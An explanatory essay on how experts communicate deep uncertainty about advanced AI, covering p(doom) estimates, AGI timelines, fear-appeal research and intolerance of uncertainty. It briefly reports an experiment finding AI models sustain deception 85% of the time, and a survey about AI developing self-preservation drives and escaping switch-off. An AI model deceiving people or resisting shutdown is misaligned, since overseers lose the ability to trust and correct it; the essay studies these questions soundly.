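# Communicating Deep Uncertainty About Advanced AI

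## What is uncertain about advanced AI

Uncertainty communication is the study of how experts tell other people what they do not know, and how this affects what those people think, feel and do. Most of the research concerns fields such as climate projections, medical evidence and economic statistics. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer and more difficult subject. The term "advanced AI" usually refers to systems that could match or beat skilled people at most mental work, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). There is no settled method for estimating when such systems will arrive or how likely they are to cause terrible harm. People who have spent years on these questions give arrival dates decades apart, and their probabilities of catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds.

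Some of these estimates now reach the general public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026) cited the remark in *The problem with P(doom)*, observing that "p(doom)" had suddenly become a mainstream term. It refers to a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Other serious people give estimates a hundred times lower.

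### Chance and ignorance

Experts are unsure about AI for two reasons that people conflate in ordinary speech. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chance determines which face will land upward, but a player may also not know what the faces show.

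Suppose a player has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and wants to put a number on rolling a star. She could say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces she has seen. She could say 1/6, because she is sure of only one star, or 4/6, because she is sure of only two blanks. The first number estimates how likely a star is, the second measures how much of the evidence positively supports one, and the third measures how far a star remains possible. If she saw the hidden faces, all three numbers would be the same.

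Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so looking at a die that has already been rolled removes it, but looking can't remove the uncertainty that chance creates about the next roll. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that forecasts usually contain both kinds, since further knowledge would change the prediction. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI comes more from ignorance than from chance. Break-ins to computer networks happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count. Researchers do have some rates, such as the result of an experiment Lohn cites, which suggests that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time. But that rate doesn't show when a model would start to deceive anyone outside a laboratory, or how society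 would respond.

### Deep uncertainty and its ancestors

Economists have argued about this kind of ignorance for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the probabilities, as insurers can with house fires, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual for that. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, devised a choice that shows how people decide between options with measurable and unmeasurable odds.

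An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. Before drawing a ball, she chooses between a bet that pays $100 if it is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. She then chooses between two more bets on the same urn, one that pays $100 for red or yellow and one that pays $100 for black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, which covers exactly 60 balls.

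No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red in the first offer must think black has a chance below 1/3. Someone who prefers black or yellow in the second must think red or yellow has a chance below 2/3. Red accounts for 1/3, so yellow must have less than 1/3, which leaves black with more than 1/3. The player took the known odds both times. Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for preferring known probabilities to unknown ones, even when the unknown ones may be no worse. It shows up in choices between bets and differs from intolerance of uncertainty, which is a disposition to find uncertainty itself distressing.

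Ellsberg's player knows how many balls there are, which colours are possible and what a win is worth. Deep uncertainty is a term for decisions where people know less than that. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, defines it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

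Forecasters do not know which models of advanced AI to trust. An example from van der Bles and colleagues illustrates the problem. Someone flips a coin and covers it, and an onlooker gives heads a probability of one half. But if a trickster supplied the coin, it might have two heads, and it is hard to put a number on how far to trust the supplier. AI forecasters face a similar difficulty when they decide whether past trends in AI progress will continue, stall or become self-reinforcing. They also disagree about what would be a good outcome. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when the world should build AGI, with options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible", and found little consensus even within a single profession.

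The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Van der Bles and colleagues list eight other schemes for classifying uncertainty and report no agreement on a general one. "Ambiguity", for example, means doubt about the probabilities in one scheme and doubt about the outcomes in another.

### When AGI might arrive

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The most systematic current source of expert timelines is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations who answer a new survey each month. LEAP also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

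The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April to May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

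Readers can easily overlook that the panel's even chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving at all, which the panel considered 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, and by a rough interpolation it passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

Leaders of the big AI companies expect human-level or superhuman AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029, according to a summary by Murphy and colleagues. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate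 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP's figures, for a similar but not identical threshold, imply only about a 20% chance by 2039.

The AI Futures group changed its mind quickly. In August its most bullish member had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest influence on the group was an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote in haste and may have made modelling errors. They are also calling for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, which will make some readers trust the forecast less.

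Recent evidence gives some reason to think the panel's dates are too late. In the spring, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that expert surveys have drifted toward earlier dates for about a decade, and warns that framing, anchoring and the choice of respondents affect the answers. None of this evidence tests forecasts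 that reach decades ahead.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ even more. Lohn starts from a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%, 250 times as high. The organisers chose the groups for their opposing views, so the two figures do not show where most experts stand. In a separate study, the median superforecaster estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

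Newer figures come from LEAP's survey of May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers for two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers without assuming either scenario, alongside forecasts the institute now collects from four leading AI models.

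| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Who | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | LEAP experts | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | LEAP experts | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
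| The same, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | LEAP experts | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | LEAP experts | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Four AI models | 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | Lohn |
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | Sceptical group | 0.1% | Lohn |
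| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | Concerned group | 25% | Lohn |

### What a wide range can mean

A range such as "2039 to 2065" can describe one person's uncertainty. LEAP asks each panelist for several points on a distribution, and those two years are the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles. The 26 years between them show how unsure a typical panelist is, and that gap would exist even if all the panelists gave identical answers.

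A range can also describe disagreement between people who may each be fairly confident. On AI's role in drug discovery, the top quarter of LEAP's experts expect most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 to come from drugs that AI discovered, and the bottom quarter expect less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in the panel's first three surveys to forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. The two look much alike on a chart, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the bands in one of their figures, which show how far the experts' median forecasts differ, are not confidence intervals. Listeners who hear that each expert is unsure may decide to wait for better evidence, while those who hear that the experts disagree may ask whom to trust.

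Estimates may also differ because the people giving them have different events in mind. The same panel gave a 62% chance to a harmful AI event by 2050 and 2% to a catastrophe by then, because the "event" needed only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts about risks through 2030, a "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Those experts gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% to an AI catastrophe by 2030. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the experts' estimate of AI catastrophe this decade.

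Even careful work can be imprecise about definitions. Lohn describes the figures of 0.1% and 25% as estimates of "existential catastrophe" in one place and of "extinction" in another, although the study behind them also counted a collapse from which humanity never recovers. LEAP's question about AGI is strictly about whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could happen before it does or some years after. Similar wording caused trouble in LEAP's first survey, where the much-quoted 23% for a "rapid progress" world by 2030 came from a question about what panelists would say in 2030. After readers objected that this was different from the probability of the event, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded the result in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

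### Why the experts disagree

Better definitions would close some of the gap between AI experts, but probably not most of it. Field's survey is one of the few attempts to find out what else divides them. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk and how familiar they were with technical terms.

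The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation. Respondents in the "tool" cluster also wanted AGI sooner and knew less of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the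 rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from considered disagreement. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The response rate was 10%, so those who replied may be unusual, and most of the safety researchers among them came through the fellowship that funded the work. Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people got that far, too few to detect a small effect.

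Other work points to differences in how people reason. Lohn reports that the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly, and doubted long chains of argument. Forecasters of timelines can also expect the same test results but draw different conclusions from them. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a company founder who has argued that AGI is decades away, is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress toward human-level AI.

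Past accuracy also does not show whom to believe about catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on them.

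These figures therefore reflect personal doubt, disagreement and shifting definitions, and there is almost no record of past cases to check them against. Presenting a single number would hide most of this, but a full account might frighten some listeners, leave some unable to decide, and give others a reason to ignore the subject.

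## Paralysis, dismissal and a proportionate response

Someone who hears that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 25% still has to decide how much to worry and whether to act. A response is proportionate when the effort and money it takes fit the size of the risk and the good it would do. For many people, that may mean doing very little. Two common failures are paralysis and dismissal. Paralysis means taking a risk seriously but failing, because of distress or indecision, to take a useful and available step. Dismissal means setting a risk aside because it is uncertain, without weighing the evidence.

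Paralysis and dismissal usually end in inaction, but so do several more sensible states of mind. An observer who sees only that someone did nothing cannot tell which of these caused it.

### What paralysis and dismissal are not

Someone with good reasons to wait puts off a step because she expects to learn something that could change her choice and thinks the delay will do little harm. She can name what she is waiting for and roughly when it will come. A paralysed person may also say that she is waiting, but no particular piece of news would lead her to act.

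A reasoned sceptic has looked at the evidence and found it weak. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines each step of the argument made by two well-known warnings, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: that AI would improve itself explosively, that the result would be far more intelligent than people, and that its goals would prove lethal. Even if El Louadi were wrong about every step, this would not be dismissal. By contrast, a *Washington Post* piece quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses extreme risks, called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Any disaster that has not happened yet is hypothetical, so the label alone is no reason to set this one aside.

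Information avoidance is turning away from news about a risk. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions to alarming messages that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953: letting attention drift, attacking the communicator, and avoiding the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat. Someone who stops reading about AI because it upsets her may still have done everything useful she could, so her avoidance becomes paralysis only if it keeps her from a step worth taking.

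People can worry about AI, and even lose sleep over it now and then, and still work, vote and plan as well as before. Overreaction, the opposite failure to paralysis, means giving up more than the risk justifies.

### Three hard cases

Someone who believes there is a 10% risk of catastrophe but sees nothing she can do about it isn't paralysed. She may be right that no useful step is available. If she is wrong, and a letter to her representative or a change of career would help a little, she lacks information about her options. She is paralysed only if she knows of such a step, thinks it worthwhile, and still doesn't take it because the subject makes her feel sick or because she can't choose between two organisations to support. People disagree about which steps against AI risk are useful, so anyone who calls the public paralysed should first say what the public ought to be doing.

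A second person reads "0.1% to 25%" and concludes that nobody knows anything. This is dismissal if she stops there. The figures show deep disagreement, but they also contain information. Even a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean an expected eight million deaths. Pancost, a climate scientist, makes the general point with the example of a parent whose child wants to kick a lion. The parent doesn't know how the lion will respond, but knows enough to stop the child. "Nobody knows anything" also supports calm no more than panic, since it would equally allow a risk of 90%. If she had gone on to ask why the two groups disagreed, she would have been weighing the evidence.

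A third person, aged 30, stops saving for old age because of AI. She has acted, so she is neither paralysed nor dismissive about AI. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill her before she retires, each dollar she saves loses only about a tenth of its expected value. She might reasonably save slightly less, but saving nothing is an overreaction. If she put the chance at 95%, her behaviour would fit her belief, and any argument should be about the belief. If she had instead stopped because pension statements fill her with dread about the future, she would be paralysed, and the risk she was neglecting would be poverty in old age.

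### Does a wide range justify waiting?

People often treat a wide range of estimates as a reason to hold off. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously.
2. So nobody yet knows how large the risk is.
3. Research will narrow the estimates.
4. A precaution now will have been a waste if the risk turns out to be small.
5. The same precaution later would work about as well.
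6. So it is better to wait.

The range supports only the first two statements. It doesn't show whether research will narrow the estimates, which for AI depends on the question. Evidence about what AI systems can do arrives every month, and the AI Futures Project moved its timelines a long way between August and November 2026. Evidence about catastrophe comes more slowly, and forecasters' records don't yet show whose estimates to trust.

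Whether acting now would be a waste depends on the precaution. A long pause in AI development would be very expensive if the danger proved imaginary. A rule that companies must report serious incidents would cost far less, and it would also produce some of the evidence that advocates of delay want.

The argument for waiting depends mostly on the claim that a later precaution would work as well. That claim depends in turn on the timeline for advanced AI, which is disputed. The LEAP panel's dates would leave decades in which to learn, while the company leaders' dates would leave about three years at most.

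Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, ask scientists for realistic estimates of when more informative answers will arrive and plausible estimates of the risk of delay. The argument for waiting needs both and usually lacks them, and without them an appeal to uncertainty can justify delay forever. An article on Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against climate science, says that lobbyists often make such appeals and wrongly assume that uncertainty means a problem may be milder than expected, when it may also be worse.

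In one such case, a North Carolina state report projected that the sea would rise 39 inches along the Outer Banks by 2100, with a range of 15 to 55 inches. Benjamin and Budescu (2018) recount in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* that local groups who feared economic devastation campaigned against policies based on the projection, and that the local government then banned such policies. Benjamin and Budescu blame the forecast's excessive precision. Economic fears evidently mattered too, and even the low end of the range meant a rise of 15 inches.

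### Why more spread can mean more harm

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argue that uncertainty is a reason not to wait. They showed that greater uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon emissions raises the expected damage, provided that damage is a convex function of warming, meaning that each further degree does more harm than the one before.

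Uncertainty about the size of a cause can raise the expected harm even when the average size stays the same. Suppose a cause of size *x* does *x*² harm. If *x* is certainly 3, the harm is 9. If *x* has an even chance of being 1 or 5, its average is still 3, but the expected harm is 13, because going from 3 to 5 adds 16 to the harm while going from 3 to 1 removes only 8. For this function, the expected harm always equals the square of the average plus the variance, here 9 + 4. With an even chance of 0 or 6, it would be 9 + 9, or 18. *Stabilising CO2 concentration as a channel for global disaster risk mitigation* splits expected disasters in the same way, into those that would occur if the best guess were certain and an extra "uncertainty wedge", which planners leave out if they use only the best guess.

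The result rests on several assumptions:

- **Harm grows faster than its cause.** If harm simply equalled *x*, the spread would make no difference. If harm levelled off as *x* grew, for instance as its square root, the spread would lower expected harm slightly, from 1.73 to 1.62.
- **The average stays where it was.** Someone who moves from a certain 3 to an even chance of 1 or 3 has become less certain, but her expected harm has fallen from 9 to 5.
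- **Expected harm is the right measure.** People who care less about distant harms may discount them. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the discount rate is unlikely to overturn their result.

The press release for the research, *Scientists unmask the climate uncertainty monster* (2014), claimed more than the mathematics supports. It included a quotation to the effect that there can never be too much uncertainty to act. But a larger expected harm does not guarantee that a particular measure would reduce it, that the measure is worth its price, or that now is the best time to take it.

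With the same numbers, learning first can still be right. Suppose a measure costs 10 and prevents all the harm. If *x* is certainly 3, the harm is only 9 and the measure isn't worth buying. If *x* is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the expected harm is 13 and the measure is worth buying. But if a free study will soon reveal which value is correct, waiting is better. Someone who waits can accept the harm of 1 in the good case and buy the measure in the bad case, at an average cost of 5.5 instead of 10. The spread in *x* therefore increases the value of both the measure and the information.

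Waiting is dangerous if the study may come too late. If *q* is the chance that, in the bad case, the measure no longer works by the time the study reports, the expected loss from waiting rises to 5.5 + 7.5*q*. This equals the loss from acting at once when *q* is 60%. Below that, learning first has the lower expected loss. If no study is coming, waiting means an expected harm of 13. The spread between 1 and 5 is the same in all these versions, so its width can't be used to decide whether to wait. The case for learning first would be stronger if the measure couldn't be undone or might itself do damage.

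Lewandowsky's result applies to AI only in part. It concerns uncertainty about how big something is, whereas a range for p(doom) concerns how likely one fixed outcome is. Expected harm is proportional to probability, so uncertainty about the probability doesn't add to it. An even chance that the true risk is 0.1% or 25% is as bad as a known risk of 12.55%. Extinction also sets a ceiling on harm, and the harm curve has to flatten as it nears that ceiling. For smaller harms from AI, such as fraud or attacks on infrastructure, the curve may well bend upward, but its shape is a guess.

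The high estimate still matters because low estimates do not cancel it out. Someone who gives Lohn's "concerned" group a 10% chance of being right and the sceptics a 90% chance would put the risk at about 2.6%, which is 26 times the sceptics' own figure.

### From fear to action or denial

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a person who accepts that a risk is serious might still ignore it. The best-known attempt to explain this is the Extended Parallel Process Model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes how people react to fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by emphasising a danger.

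In the model, a reader first judges how bad the danger is (its severity) and how likely it is to affect her (her susceptibility). If either seems low, she loses interest and stops there. If the threat seems real, she becomes afraid, and fear leads her to consider what she could do. She then judges whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

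A reader who feels both threatened and able to act tries to control the danger by thinking about it and taking protective steps. A reader who feels threatened but helpless tries to control her fear instead. According to the summary of the model in *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a review of research on fear in language, she may then deny the message, avoid it or turn against whoever sent it.

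Witte's model implies that a person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and sees nothing she can do about it won't stay in that state for long. Since she can't reduce the danger, she will be tempted to reduce her fear by reading less or deciding that the estimate was overblown. A wide range would make this easy, because she could choose a low figure from it, such as 0.1%. People can therefore dismiss the risk because they never felt threatened or because they felt threatened and helpless. More evidence of danger might help the first group but make the second more dismissive.

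Witte's model is less useful for understanding indecision. It does not cover cases where a reader can't choose among several plausible responses, or where experts disagree about whether any of them works. Nor does it explain why uncertain news leaves some people less able to act than others, a tendency clinicians study as inhibitory intolerance of uncertainty.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

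If helplessness turns fear into denial, a frightening message that offers no remedy should do more harm than good. The largest test of that prediction is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none.

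Frightening messages had an average effect of *d* = 0.29. The typical person who saw one moved 0.29 standard deviations toward its advice, which put her ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an effect of 0.43, and those without one had an effect of 0.21. The efficacy statement roughly doubled the effect, as Witte would expect, but fear without it still persuaded people a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the difference in effect was close to zero (−0.05), though with a wide margin of error.

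The doubling comes mostly from comparing different studies on different subjects, so efficacy statements may not fully explain it. Some experiments varied efficacy directly. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on anti-smoking messages, threat had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when efficacy was high (0.81), with almost 280 people in each comparison. In a much smaller experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the message with no efficacy statement did best.

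*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute among researchers in which opponents argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. What people say after a message also poorly predicts what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

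A bigger problem with applying this research to AI is that a warning about extinction usually doesn't recommend anything an ordinary reader can do alone. By definition, a fear appeal comes with a recommendation, and in Tannenbaum's studies this was usually an individual action, such as wearing a helmet or having a test. Fear appeals also had twice the effect when they recommended one-time actions rather than repeated ones (0.43 against 0.21). The finding that fear works even without an efficacy statement comes from people who had been told what to do, so it is weak evidence about people who haven't.

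Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person's efforts hardly affect it. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, argue that dire climate messages threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the science. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they first had 97 Berkeley undergraduates read news articles that began with the same facts but ended with either apocalyptic warnings or possible solutions. Those who read the warnings became more sceptical of global warming, especially if they had agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". In a second experiment, 45 online volunteers unscrambled sentences, and half of them were given sentences about justice prevailing. All of them then watched a video of children threatened by global warming. Those who had unscrambled the sentences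 about justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to cut their emissions.

People often cite these results as proof that dire warnings backfire, but the evidence is thin. The two endings in the first experiment differed in how much hope they gave as well as in how dire they were, so the solutions may explain most of the difference in response. Everyone in the second experiment saw the same frightening video, so it can't show whether the video itself made people more sceptical. With about 22 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect size of around 0.85 or larger, three times the average that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals.

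A far larger study had more complicated results. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used "doom and gloom" to provoke negative emotions, and a control group read a literary passage. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do up to eight pages of dull work, picking out numbers that fitted a rule, and the researchers had a tree planted for each page.

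The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other. It also reduced the number of trees that people earned and, among those whose belief in climate change was low to moderate, support for climate policies. The increase in sharing, which takes little effort, and the decrease in trees, which took effort to earn, are roughly what a communicator who fears paralysis would predict.

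Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience, since the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some messages still reduced planting, and five others, not including the gloomy one, now appeared to increase it. They suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting trees seem futile, which would be a failure of response efficacy, but they did not test this. They also estimated people's earlier beliefs instead of asking about them beforehand, so the evidence for a backfire among doubters is weaker than the evidence for the average effects.

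The closest experiment on AI concerns an ordinary choice, whether to trust a chatbot with a health question. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or cards describing the risks. The cards were general or specific to health, and some versions also explained why chatbots make such errors. The cards reduced trust (*d* = −0.45) but did not make people more confident in judging when to rely on a chatbot. That confidence was higher among people who already knew more about AI and lower among those less inclined to analytical thinking.

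Learning about a risk, then, didn't by itself help people decide. But lower confidence isn't always bad. Among people who saw only the generic disclaimer, those who understood chatbots least felt most confident in their judgement. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone put off a decision, so their results concern the indecision that can lead to paralysis, not paralysis itself.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

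Some critics want to set extinction risk aside because, they say, talking about it distracts people from the harm AI does now, rather than because the risk is uncertain. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers can test whether talking about extinction risk distracts audiences in this way.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, one group's about AI catastrophe, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed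 in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

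The argument that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms is therefore weak at the level of individual opinion, at least in the minutes after someone reads a few headlines. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into its premises and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that attention to immediate harms has not declined, and has in some cases grown, while people have talked more about extinction.

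Hoes and Gilardi's participants also considered a catastrophe about as serious as the present harms but much less likely. In Witte's terms, they saw the threat as severe but did not feel susceptible to it, and his model predicts that people in that position lose interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that their own side's warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, because people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and do not see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages describe closer harms such as lost jobs. They wrote ten months before the warnings of September 2026 gave extinction far more publicity, so their account of public indifference may be out of date.

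*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Their experiment tested individuals, so it can't settle whether institutions are distracted. A reader can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a regulator with a fixed number of staff has to take people off one problem to put them on the other.

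## Intolerance of uncertainty as clinicians measure it

Intolerance of uncertainty might explain why the same news stops one person from acting and barely troubles another. Clinical psychologists developed the idea for patients who worry too much. They treat it as a lasting trait that can make people react badly to uncertainty even when a bad outcome is unlikely.

### From chronic worry to fear of the unknown

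Intolerance of uncertainty came from work on generalised anxiety disorder, in which people worry excessively on most days for at least six months and find it hard to stop. Hebert (2015), in *Facing the Unknown*, traces the idea to researchers at Laval University in Quebec who noticed that a standard treatment for anxiety wasn't working. The treatment helped patients re-estimate how likely a feared event was and how bad it would be, but patients with generalised anxiety said they kept worrying unless they could be absolutely certain. Hearing that a disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance did not help them much, because it could still happen.

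In 1994 Mark Freeston, Michel Dugas, Robert Ladouceur and their colleagues proposed that these patients held negative beliefs about uncertainty itself, and worried in order to feel some control over it. Dugas and others turned this into a model of the disorder in 1998. In their model, an uncertain situation prompts a "what if?" question, and someone who can't bear uncertainty tries to remove it by thinking through every possible outcome. Three other habits keep the worry going, which are believing that worry is useful, seeing problems as bad in themselves, and pushing upsetting thoughts away. *Worry and intolerance of uncertainty* (Wilson, 2025) tested part of the model on adults with the disorder. Neither the belief that worry is useful nor the avoidance of thoughts helped explain how intolerance of uncertainty leads to worry.

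Nicholas Carleton, a psychologist at the University of Regina in Canada, applied the idea much more broadly. In *Fear of the unknown* (2016), he proposed that fear of the unknown "may be a, or possibly the, fundamental fear" underlying anxiety and neuroticism. His other candidates, according to *A preliminary comparison of fundamental fears related to anxiety*, were the fears of death and pain. An AI catastrophe would involve death as well as the unknown, so someone distressed by the subject may not be intolerant of uncertainty at all.

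Researchers have never settled on one definition of intolerance of uncertainty. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* (Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka, 2025) identifies three different ideas in the literature and illustrates them with a mountain hike on a day with a 5% chance of a storm. One hiker stays at home because getting cold and wet seems so awful that even a small chance of it is unacceptable. Another stays at home because 5% feels like much more than 5%. A third can't stand not knowing when the storm would arrive, and either looks for more information or gives up on the hike. Only people like the third hiker, who mind missing information, have a special reason to be troubled by a wide range of expert estimates.

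### The two questionnaires

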